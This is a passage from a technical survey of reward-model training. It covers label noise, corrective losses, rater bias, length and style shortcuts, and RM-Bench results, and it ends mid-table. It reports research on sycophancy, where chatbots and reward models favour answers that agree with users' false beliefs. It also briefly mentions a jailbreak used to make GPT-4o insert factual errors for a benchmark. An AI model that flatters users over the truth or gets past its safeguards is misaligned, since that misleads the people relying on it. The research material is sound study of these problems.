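Sun and colleagues suggest having raters compare answers to different questions, which usually differ more in quality than answers to the same question. This improved results in their simulations, which used an existing reward model in place of human raters. But it lowers the error rate by replacing hard comparisons with easier ones, so it is less obviously useful for teaching a model to detect a wrong word.

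Large networks can also memorise wrong labels. The shrinkage argument assumes that a network averages over right and wrong labels on similar pairs, but a network with billions of weights can fit each label separately. Wang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter reward model on HH-RLHF and found that its predicted probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. If the model had averaged over labels with 16% flipped, they would have stayed between 16% and 84%. After the first pass through the data, accuracy on the training pairs kept rising, while accuracy on held-out pairs stopped improving and fell somewhat.

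Zhang's team measured the effect of label errors by randomly flipping labels in three public datasets. They trained a three-billion-parameter reward model on each version and tested it on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent.

| Training data | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 83.9 | 69.4 | 60.6 |
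| UltraFeedback | 71.8 | 70.2 | 66.5 |
| HH-RLHF | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |

Random errors flip labels uniformly, which should leave the order of every pair intact, but flipping a fifth of the Skywork labels lowered the model's score by 14 points. The model trained on HH-RLHF lost little, probably because its score was lower to begin with.

### A vote of ten reward models

Wang and colleagues tried to find the wrong labels in HH-RLHF. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs, shuffled into a different order each time. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's score and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, which means the models tended to prefer the answer the rater had rejected, even though all ten had trained on the recorded labels.

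In one pair, which answered a question about studying for a test, the rater rejected the answer that the models scored higher, and the average margin was −5.86. In another, two chatbots each responded to a request for a running plan with a short question about what the user wanted. The average margin was 0.003, which is reasonable for such similar replies. In a third pair, the chosen answer refused to reveal a singer's home address and the rejected one provided it, and the average margin was 9.16.

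To check the vote, the team had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs, which the models had not trained on. They sorted these pairs by average margin into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels on 16.4% of the group with the lowest margins, 54.4% of a group with margins near zero and 95.6% of the group with the highest.

The team then divided the training pairs into ten equal groups by average margin and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the lowest two groups did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two scored about 50%. The other groups produced useful models, although the group with the highest margins did not produce the best one. When the team flipped the labels in the lowest two groups and trained again, validation accuracy improved.

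The vote can misidentify wrong labels because all ten models learned from the same data. Suppose 80% of the labels in a dataset favour the longer answer, and the other 20% favour a shorter, correct answer. All ten models could learn to favour length and give the second group negative margins. A model trained on that group alone would do worse than chance on validation labels from the same raters, and flipping the group's labels would raise validation accuracy while teaching the model to favour wrong answers. The experiment therefore shows that the lowest pairs conflict with the main pattern in the data. GPT-4's labels are better evidence that the labels on these pairs are wrong, but GPT-4 could share the raters' bias toward longer answers.

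One of the team's results suggests that not all of these labels are random errors. Ordinary training scored higher on the original validation labels than the methods that flipped or softened suspect labels. If the suspect labels were random flips, fitting them could not help a model predict other raters' labels, so at least some of them probably follow a pattern, which may or may not be a mistake.

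Correcting the labels did help in reinforcement learning. GPT-4 judged language models trained with the corrected reward models to be clearly less harmful, with a smaller gain in helpfulness. Each comparison used only about 100 prompts.

### Noise estimates for public datasets

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the label noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels conflicting with a classifier's predictions.

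| Dataset | Labelled by | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and a language model | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | people | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | a language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 39.0% |
| SHP | people | 47.8% |

The two highest figures probably overstate the share of wrong pairs. The team counted 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, nearly twice its number of pairs, which suggests they treated each answer as a separate sample. A good answer that lost to a better one would then look mislabelled. The vote of ten models put the share of wrong pairs in HH-RLHF at about 25%. The agreement rate of 63% implies a similar share, if the researchers and the crowd workers erred equally often.

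The low figures may miss consistent errors, because Cleanlab finds labels that are inconsistent with the rest of the dataset. GPT-4 produced the UltraFeedback ratings. If it consistently overrated fluent wrong answers, those ratings would fit the pattern, and Cleanlab would be unlikely to flag them.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Write the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss as $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin in favour of the recorded choice. Label smoothing treats every label as right with probability $1-\alpha$:

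$$L_{\text{smooth}}=(1-\alpha)\,\ell(m)+\alpha\,\ell(-m)=\ell(m)+\alpha m.$$

The second form follows from the identity $\ell(-m)=\ell(m)+m$. This loss is lowest at $m=\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, which is about 2.2 for $\alpha=0.1$. Widening the margin beyond that point raises the loss, so the network is less likely to fit a memorised label with extreme confidence.

If the flip rate is known, a developer can instead choose a loss whose average over flipped and unflipped labels equals the ordinary loss on the true labels:

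$$L_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(m)-e\,\ell(-m)}{1-2e}=\ell(m)-\frac{e}{1-2e}\,m.$$

To check this, let $m$ be the margin in the true direction. Flipping the label reverses its sign, so the average loss is $(1-e)L_{\text{corrected}}(m)+e\,L_{\text{corrected}}(-m)$. The $\ell(-m)$ terms cancel, leaving $\frac{(1-e)^2-e^2}{1-2e}\,\ell(m)=\ell(m)$.

Flipped labels shrink the margins a reward model learns. Smoothing shrinks them further, while correction widens them to compensate. The correction adds $e/(1-2e)$ to the gradient weight of every pair, whatever its margin. This addition is 0.33 at a flip rate of 20% and 2 at 40%, which is twice the largest possible weight under the ordinary loss. The additions average out properly over many similar pairs. But if a network memorises individual pairs, it can lower the corrected loss without limit by widening the margin on every recorded label,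 including the wrong ones.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, smoothing and correction both improved accuracy when 20% of the preference labels were flipped, but not when 40% were. Averaged over five test results, accuracy at 20% was 67.8% with the ordinary loss, 69.9% with smoothing and 70.0% with correction. At 40%, it was 62.8%, 61.9% and 62.3%, respectively.

Sun and colleagues tested a simpler alternative to the Bradley-Terry loss, a classifier that predicts whether each answer won or lost without considering which answer it was compared with. In their simulations, 5% to 38% of the labels were wrong. The Bradley-Terry loss did better when the error rate was below 10%, but the classifier's performance fell less as errors increased.

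### Removing suspect pairs

Developers can also drop pairs whose labels look wrong. A high loss suggests a wrong label, but a reward model that selects its own training data tends to keep the labels that match its existing mistakes. Zhang's team therefore trained two reward models together. In each batch, each model trained on the pairs that had the lowest loss under the other. Both models trained on easy pairs before hard ones, which kept them learning at a similar pace.

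After the team flipped 40% of the HH-RLHF labels, this method reached 74.4% on RewardBench, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training and 67.6% for a single model that filtered its own data. Of the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, 83% had flipped labels. The method also raised accuracy from 66.5% to 77.6% when the team flipped no labels, which suggests that many of the original labels are unhelpful.

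A correct label on a difficult pair can also produce a high loss. If a reward model scores a fluent wrong answer above the correct one, the correct label will look like an error, and checking it against a second model that ranks the pair the same way will give the same result. Flipping labels at random does not test for this problem, because the flips don't depend on what the answers contain.

Pan and colleagues use a different filter, which compares each label with the scores of similar answers and removes the samples that fit worst, in a proportion equal to the estimated noise rate. With 20% of the labels flipped, it reduced the mean squared error on HelpSteer from 0.083 to 0.063. The theory behind it assumes that answers with similar internal representations deserve similar scores. This is doubtful for the two short answers about Schrödinger's cat, which differ in one word although only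 one answer is correct.

Flipping suspect labels keeps the pairs in the data, and some evidence suggests that it can improve correctness. On RewardBench 2, the experimental Skywork model trained with flipped pairs scored 3.3 points higher on Factuality and 5.5 points higher on Math than the version trained without them. Part of the gain may come from having more training data.

### Graded and soft labels

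Some datasets record how much better the rater found the chosen answer, on a scale from "slightly better" to "significantly better". In principle, training can then rely less on close calls, where random errors are most common. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares three common ways to use these grades. In the table, $z$ is the grade, and the developer sets $c_z$ or $p_z$ by hand.

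| Method | Loss | Typical values, strongest grade first |
|---|---|---|
| Required margin | $-\log\sigma(m-c_z)$ | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Scaled loss | $-c_z\log\sigma(m)$ | 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft label | $-p_z\log\sigma(m)-(1-p_z)\log\sigma(-m)$ | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

The soft-label loss is label smoothing with a different $\alpha$ for each grade. It is lowest at a margin of 2.9 for the strongest grade and 0.6 for the weakest.

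Afsharrad's team propose learning the boundaries between grades from the data. For a positive grade $k$, their model gives the probability

$$P(z=k)=\sigma(\zeta_{k+1}-m)-\sigma(\zeta_k-m),$$

where $\zeta_k$ and $\zeta_{k+1}$ are the learned lower and upper boundaries of the grade. Trained on HelpSteer2, a set of human comparisons with seven grades, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model made 282 errors on RewardBench with this loss and 433 with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. With two other backbones, one of the simpler methods did better. The average size of the wrong margins also fell, from 3.83 to 0.50, but part of that drop may reflect a difference in scale, because the new method penalises large boundaries and so tends to keep all margins small.

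When several raters label the same pair, the share who prefer an answer can be used as its soft label. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that a Bradley-Terry model can represent a split vote only as a small margin, even when the answers differ greatly in a way that divides the raters. Their model predicts a mean score and a variance for each answer. Comparisons alone cannot determine both, because doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves every preference probability unchanged. They therefore add rough labels marking whether each answer is above a low quality threshold and whether it is above a high one.

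Response times are another possible signal, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons by response time, but only within groups such as one rater's answers, because some people are faster than others. In tests with simulated raters, the method matched the performance of the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with 61–83% of the data. Real raters, however, may also decide quickly when they are confident but wrong.

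Afsharrad and colleagues also tested their method on noisy grades. Moving every grade up or down by one step barely changed RewardBench accuracy, which was 84.6% with the shift and 84.3% without it. Such a shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses a preference. Replacing half of the grades with random ones, which reverses about a fifth of the preferences, lowered accuracy to 75.7%.

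The effect on correctness was much smaller. On RM-Bench, the model trained on the original grades scored 55.8% in mathematics and 51.5% in code, while the model trained with half of the grades replaced at random scored 55.7% and 50.0%. These scores had little room to fall because they started near 50%, so the small drop does not prove that the original labels were free of noise in these subjects. But the model trained on the original labels scored 87.3% on RM-Bench's safety questions, so random errors are unlikely to be the main reason it did so poorly in mathematics and code.

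## Raters who do not notice the mistake

Collecting more labels averages out random labelling errors, but not a bias that raters share. If each rater has a 60% chance of preferring a confident wrong answer to a plainer right one, the majority of five labels favours the wrong answer 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 labels does so 98% of the time.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters can acquire the same bias from working under the same conditions, and that checking whether they agree does not remove it.

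### Factual errors that crowdworkers miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected two kinds of judgment on 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by language models. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten types of error, including factual errors, repetition and refusals of reasonable requests. A separate group rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, without seeing the list of errors.

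The team then used the error marks to predict the quality ratings with a Lasso regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights and sets the weights of weak predictors to zero. Each weight estimates how much an error lowers the rating. Refusals had the largest weight, and factual errors had a much smaller one.

The small weight could mean that raters didn't notice factual errors, or that they noticed them but cared little. It could also partly reflect unreliable error marks, since noise in a predictor usually shrinks its weight. Crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors (0.64) than about refusals (0.94), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

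A second experiment tested whether crowdworkers notice factual errors in texts by language models, which had hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively. The crowdworkers were asked to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, and the three authors checked a sample of the texts themselves. The table shows the percentage of texts marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

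| Writing style | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authors found the most errors in the authoritative texts, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. They checked only about 60 texts per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. They also knew what effect they were looking for. But neither problem is likely to explain why they marked errors about eleven times as often as the crowdworkers did in authoritative texts, and less than twice as often in cautious ones.

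Texts that crowdworkers considered more assertive also received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may sound more confident, so the correlation does not prove that tone raised the ratings. If tone did raise them, raters who overlooked the error in an assertive wrong answer could rate it above a cautious correct one.

Raters also miss errors when they check one sentence at a time. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual judgments matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time, compared with 80.6% for majority votes and 87.7% for an AI model that searched the web.

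Sentences had five or six ratings on average. If each rating were independently right 75.1% of the time, a majority of five would be right about 90% of the time. The majority was actually right much less often, so on some sentences the raters must have been close to guessing or have mostly made the same mistake.

### Answers that agree with the user's mistake

Raters may also favour an answer because it agrees with the user. When a chatbot tells users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth, researchers call it sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference among raters in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, then used these comparisons to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the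 best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

The team then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a sycophantic answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

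These percentages do not estimate how often the model errs on ordinary answers, because each sycophantic answer was the one that a similar reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. The 95% figure also comes from comparing a persuasive answer with a correction that gives no details, so it may partly reflect a preference for detail.

Crowdworkers showed a similar weakness. Five people without internet access compared each sycophantic answer with an explained correction. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The raters had not written the prompts, so they were not simply rewarding agreement with their own statements, though some may have shared the misconception.

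Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how a bias of this kind passes from raters to a reward model. Let $y_1$ be an answer that agrees with a user's false belief and $y_0$ one that corrects it. If the reward model fits the raters' preferences exactly, then

$$E[r(x,y_1)]-E[r(x,y_0)]=E\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right],$$

where the averages are over answers that the language model might give. The difference in average score therefore equals the raters' average log odds of preferring agreement. The result assumes unlimited data, so collecting more labels from the same raters cannot remove the bias.

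The strength of each preference matters as well as its direction. Suppose raters compare one correction with each of ten agreeing answers. They prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time for nine of the ten, and 5% of the time for the tenth. The log odds of preferring the agreeing answer are 0.20 for each of the nine and −2.94 for the tenth, which average to −0.11. The correction therefore scores above the average agreeing answer but below nine of them, so best-of-N sampling would usually return an agreeing answer.

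Shapira and colleagues also measured the bias in public reward models, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that did not. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those questions as N grew, and less common on the others. The experiment does not show that raters caused the bias, since a reward model that cannot identify the right answer might also favour the user's suggestion.

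Preference labels are probably not the main source of sycophancy in finished chatbots. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open language models after each stage of training, using three sycophancy tests. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they were afterward. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

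The labels in those datasets still leaned towards sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's hidden states associated with sycophancy, and in all three model families the chosen answers scored higher along it than the rejected ones. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to favour sycophancy even if the language model had mostly become sycophantic earlier.

### Close answers and hidden differences

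Xing's model of limited attention is one way to describe what raters miss. Its log odds are $\ell=\eta+\beta\,\Delta^{*}$, where $\eta$ is a default pull from things like tone or format, $\Delta^{*}$ is the true difference between the answers, and $\beta$ is the attention that difference receives, which can vary from pair to pair.

Raters can split 60–40 on a pair because the answers are close, as when two correct proofs differ slightly in clarity, or because the difference is hidden, as when one of two proofs has a sign error in the middle. More attention would change the split only when the difference is hidden. If raters gave full attention ($\beta=1$) to a hidden difference of 4, the share picking the better answer would rise from 60% to 98%.

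To prove that labels alone cannot distinguish these cases, Xing chooses arbitrary values $v_i$ for the answers and arbitrary non-negative attention $\beta_{ij}$ for each pair, and then sets

$$\eta_{ij}=\ell_{ij}-\beta_{ij}(v_i-v_j).$$

Substituting this into the model reproduces the observed log odds exactly, so the same labels are consistent with the correct answer being much better or being worse. Ruling out default pulls helps only partly, because any values that agree with the majority on every pair still fit the data.

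Low attention also makes labels much less informative. Suppose there is no default pull, attention is known, and a developer wants to identify the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error. Xing's lower bound on the number of labels is

$$n\ge\frac{1.62}{\beta\delta\tanh(\beta\delta/2)},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the true difference. For $\delta=4$, the bound is 21 labels when $\beta=0.1$ and about 2,000 when $\beta=0.01$. A default pull can make the task impossible. With $\Delta^{*}=4$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\eta=-0.8$, the log odds are −0.4, so 60% of raters pick the wrong answer however many raters there are.

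The results of Hosking and colleagues suggest that an authoritative tone could both lower $\beta$, by making errors harder to notice, and shift $\eta$ towards the assertive answer, because raters like how it sounds.

### Correct majorities, wrong ranking

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even if the majority is right about every pair. For example, suppose three answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and there is no default pull. The observed log odds are $t$ for A over B, $t$ for A over C, and $5t$ for B over C, where $t$ is a small positive number. The corresponding attention values are $t$, $t/2$ and $5t$. This could happen if B and C have the same layout, which makes their differences easy to see, while A solves the problem in another way.

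No set of scores can match all three log odds. If A scores $t$ above B and B scores $5t$ above C, then A must score $6t$ above C, but the observed figure is $t$. A Bradley-Terry model has to compromise. Let its scores be $x$ for A, $y$ for B and 0 for C, and suppose each pair has the same number of labels. At the minimum of the loss, the derivatives with respect to $x$ and $y$ are zero:

$$[\sigma(t)-\sigma(x-y)]+[\sigma(t)-\sigma(x)]=0,$$
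$$-[\sigma(t)-\sigma(x-y)]+[\sigma(5t)-\sigma(y)]=0.$$

For small $u$, $\sigma(u)\approx\tfrac12+u/4$, so these conditions become

$$2x-y=2t,\qquad 2y-x=4t.$$

The solution is $x=8t/3$ and $y=10t/3$, so $x-y=-2t/3$. The model ranks B above A, although A is better and most raters prefer it to B. B gets the higher score because raters so clearly prefer it to C. Xing obtains the same values in his first example.

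The reversal persists until $t$ reaches about 0.63. At $t=0.4$, for example, raters pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, but solving the exact equations gives scores of about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B.

It also depends on which pairs the developer collects. If the A–B pair has $w$ times as many labels as each of the others, the small-$t$ solution becomes

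$$x-y=t\,\frac{w-2}{w+\tfrac12}.$$

The model ranks A first if $w$ is greater than 2. Adding labels in the original proportions leaves the ranking wrong, but concentrating new labels on A and B would correct it.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. Dropping ties and chatbot pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. Giving each chatbot a single score left 4.2% of the variation in the log odds unexplained. In simulations where a Bradley-Terry model was correct, sampling noise alone left an average of 2.5% unexplained, and it produced a share as large as 4.2% about 0.8% of the time.

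The test gives only weak support to the attention model. The misfit was small, and when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the result fell just short of the usual significance threshold ($p=0.06$). Pooling votes across many people and questions can also produce the same pattern without any differences in attention. And because the test assigns scores to whole chatbots, it does not show that raters' inattention leads reward models to prefer incorrect answers.

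Xing bases the model's formula on the theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the effort of gathering information against the benefit of a better choice. The theory yields a similar formula under certain conditions, but Xing assumes that the formula applies to preference labels in general. Because $\beta$ and $\eta$ can take different values for every pair, the model can fit any set of choice probabilities, so labels alone cannot refute it. The three-answer example proves that a reversal is possible but does not show how often real raters produce one.

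An experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle provides some direct evidence that sensitivity varies. Xing's analysis found that the most sensitive participant's choices responded about six times as strongly to a given difference as the least sensitive participant's. People also decided faster when the difference was larger, averaging 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the largest differences. Response times may be less useful for detecting hidden errors in text, since a rater who overlooks an error has no reason to decide faster or slower than one comparing two correct answers.

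### More skilled raters

Raters with more skill or practice can notice errors that others miss. When Jain and colleagues repeated their test with the same pool of crowdworkers, who by then had more experience checking facts, individual accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Expert raters cost more, but far fewer labels could be enough. In Xing's model, doubling $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the minimum number of labels from 21 to 6 for a difference of 4.

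Even expert raters can share a misconception or prefer a confident tone. They will tend to choose the correct answer only if its correctness affects their choice more than any bias towards the wrong answer does. It would therefore help to ask them which answer is correct, as well as which they prefer.

### Evidence and AI assistance

Showing raters evidence can help, but showing them an AI model's conclusions can make them less careful. Jain and colleagues tested several kinds of assistance on the 280 sentences their AI model was least confident about. Raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Search results with selected quotations raised this to 73.3%, but adding the model's reasoning and verdicts gave no clear overall improvement.

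The effect of helping raters depended on whether the AI model's verdict on a sentence was correct. When it was correct, raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help. Evidence alone raised accuracy to 79.3% when the verdict was correct and did not measurably lower it when the verdict was wrong.

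The team got its best results, 91.3% accuracy on the full set, by using the AI model's verdict where the model was confident and a majority vote of people who had seen the evidence for the other cases. But in the later round, which had more practised raters, evidence no longer improved accuracy, and showing raters the model's full output with its verdict and confidence lowered it.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that when people checked AI answers against a document, adding an AI explanation made them rely more on the answers and was associated with poorer error detection than having the document alone. Showing relevant passages instead reduced reliance, but people tended somewhat to reject answers too readily. For lists and summaries, accuracy was slightly lower with either kind of help than with the document alone.

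*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested AI judges that could search the web and run code. In many cases, but not all, these tools improved the judges' agreement with known correct labels for long factual answers, mathematics and programming. A developer who uses one AI judge to label a whole dataset still risks giving every label the same bias.

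### Automatic correctness labels

A reliable check, where one exists, removes the dependence on a rater's attention. A unit test gives a wrong program the same result whether the program is presented confidently or hesitantly. In Xing's model, this is equivalent to full attention to whatever the test covers and no default preference for a confident tone. Shapira and colleagues argue that if a label from such a check favours a wrong answer, the check was specified incorrectly.

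For questions without an answer check, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of an answer that agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from making the language model more sycophantic. The method needs a reliable way to detect that the user is wrong and that the answer agrees with them. A developer who knows the user is wrong can also label the correction as the right answer before training the reward model.

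## Style and length as false signs of a correct answer

A reward model can learn a bad rule even from labels that are all correct. If the correct answer in most pairs is also the longer one, a rule that favors longer answers matches most of the labels, but it ranks a wrong answer above a correct one whenever the wrong answer is longer. Machine learning researchers call such a rule a shortcut. Length, Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text) and a confident tone are well-documented shortcuts in reward models.

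### How length gains weight in training

Suppose judges chose the longer answer in 65% of the training pairs, and length is the only feature the model can use. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the model gives the longer answer a 65% probability of being preferred, so the longer answer scores $\log(0.65/0.35)\approx0.62$ more than the shorter one. The model learns this gap whether the judges valued length or the longer answers tended to be better in other ways.

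The model's probabilities are accurate, but it always ranks the longer answer higher, even though the judges preferred the shorter one in 35% of pairs. Best-of-N sampling with this model would therefore always return the longest answer.

Real datasets have a similar imbalance. *Patterning in Practice* cites earlier measurements in which the longer answer was chosen in 56–63% of pairs, and the scores of reward models trained on such data correlated strongly with length. Formatting also affects scores. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a standard Bradley-Terry model preferred answers with bold text 89.0% of the time and answers with lists 92.5% of the time.

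A model that can also detect factual errors may still learn about length first. Let $\Delta_k$ be the difference in feature $k$ between the chosen and the rejected answer, and $w_k$ the weight of that feature in the score. Gradient descent changes the weight at the rate

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt}=E\bigl[(1-\sigma(m))\,\Delta_k\bigr].$$

If all weights start at zero, $1-\sigma(m)$ is one half for every pair. Length differs in nearly every pair. Its $\Delta$ is $+1$ in 65% of them and $-1$ in 35%, which averages to 0.30, so its weight starts growing at a rate of 0.15. If only 5% of pairs contain a factual difference, and judges always choose the correct answer in those pairs, the factual weight starts growing at a rate of only 0.025, even though this feature never favors the wrong answer.

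If length is unrelated to correctness within that 5%, the length weight gets halfway to 0.62 after about 3 units of time, while the factual weight takes about 29 units to reach 0.62. Until then, the model scores a long wrong answer above a short correct one. More training would solve the problem in this example, but it can also cause a large network to memorise label errors. Real factual errors may take even longer to learn, because answers that differ by one word produce weak updates.

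Benchmarks can also contain shortcuts. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that in RewardBench's mathematics questions, the result is often in a box in the preferred answer and after a heading in the rejected one. A reward model could do well on these questions by recognising the box.

### How RM-Bench separates content from style

Liu and colleagues designed RM-Bench to test content and style separately. It has 129 questions on chat, 529 on mathematics, 228 on code and 441 on safety. For chat, mathematics and code, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the wrong answers, so a reward model cannot succeed by preferring the writing of a stronger model.

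For the chat questions, the team used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a language model's safeguards, to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers. Human annotators then checked both versions. For mathematics and code, GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the team used known answers or unit tests to pick one correct answer and one wrong one. The safety questions test whether a reward model scores refusals higher when a request is harmful and full answers higher when it is harmless. An uncensored language model wrote the rejected answers to the harmful requests.

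Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed with Markdown. GPT-4o's original answers were mostly in the third style, and it produced the other two by removing the formatting and then summarising. In chat, the correct answers average 40 tokens in the concise style and 423 in the formatted one. Pairing every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons:

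| Correct answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | normal | hard | hard |
| Detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Formatted | easy | easy | normal |

Easy, normal and hard accuracy are each the average over the three comparisons with that label. Style favours the correct answer in the easy comparisons and the wrong answer in the hard ones. The normal comparisons are not perfectly balanced, because the detailed wrong answers in chat average 406 tokens and the correct ones 351.

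The scores for the three answers about Schrödinger's cat show two separate weaknesses. Introducing a false word lowered the score only from 4.48 to 4.47, which shows insensitivity to content. Adding a clause then raised it from 4.47 to 4.66, which shows a style bias. Removing that bias would put the correct answer first, but only by 0.01, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a barely greater than 50% probability that the correct answer is preferred.

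Let $c$ be the reward advantage the correct answer gets from its content, and $s$ the bonus for a more elaborate style. The correct answer's margin is $c+s$ in an easy comparison, where it has the more elaborate style, $c$ in a normal one, where the styles match, and $c-s$ in a hard one, where the incorrect answer is more elaborate. A reward model that is less sensitive to content has lower normal accuracy, while a stronger style bias widens the gap between easy and hard accuracy.

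In 2024, Liu's team tested nearly 40 reward models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy on hard comparisons was only 46.6%, with 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Some other models scored higher on hard comparisons. One of them, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, used as an implicit reward model, scored 69.4% on hard comparisons but only 57.5% on easy ones, which suggests that it favoured plain answers. High accuracy on hard comparisons alone therefore does not show that a model judges content well.

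### Hard accuracy since 2024

The strongest reward models now score far above 46.6%. The table shows the 2024 Skywork model and four of the V2 models that Liu and colleagues at Skywork released in 2025.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content ($c$) | Style ($s$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
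| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 1.07 | 0.44 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 1.64 | 0.39 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 1.87 | 0.23 |

The last two columns are rough estimates that assume the content advantage is normally distributed across questions with a standard deviation of 1. Normal accuracy is then $\Phi(c)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $s$ is half the distance between $\Phi^{-1}$ of the easy accuracy and $\Phi^{-1}$ of the hard accuracy.

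On these estimates, better judgment of content accounts for most of the improvement. Raising the 2024 model's $c$ to 1.64 without changing its style bias would bring its hard accuracy to about 84%, while lowering its style bias to 0.39 without changing $c$ would bring it to only about 61%.

Cleaner data seems to have contributed most to the gain. The V2 models use the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so the gain did not come from a new loss. In an experiment with an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the small starting set did not improve the model, while adding checked pairs did. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

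How people checked the pairs also mattered. Annotators raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they also had extra guidance and tools such as search engines and AI assistants. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points. The team also searched for new pairs similar to those the current reward model ranked wrongly, which may have supplied more cases where style and correctness conflict. The scores are averages over several benchmarks, so they do not show how much each step contributed to hard accuracy on RM-Bench.

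Training data only partly explains the results, because the same 26 million pairs produced a hard accuracy of 86.5% with a Llama backbone and 70.1% with a Qwen backbone of similar size. Overlap between the training data and RM-Bench may also have raised scores, since the training pairs came from more than 40 public sources and RM-Bench takes its mathematics and code questions from public test sets.

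### Newer models that penalise long answers

Some recent reward models have the opposite length bias. Fein and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. For each problem, they took a wrong answer and a correct answer of similar length, about 180 words, and had a language model expand the correct one to about 480 words. A model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often before and after the expansion. The table shows how often each model preferred the correct answer, in percent.

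| Reward model | Correct answer short | Correct answer long | Correct answer long, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
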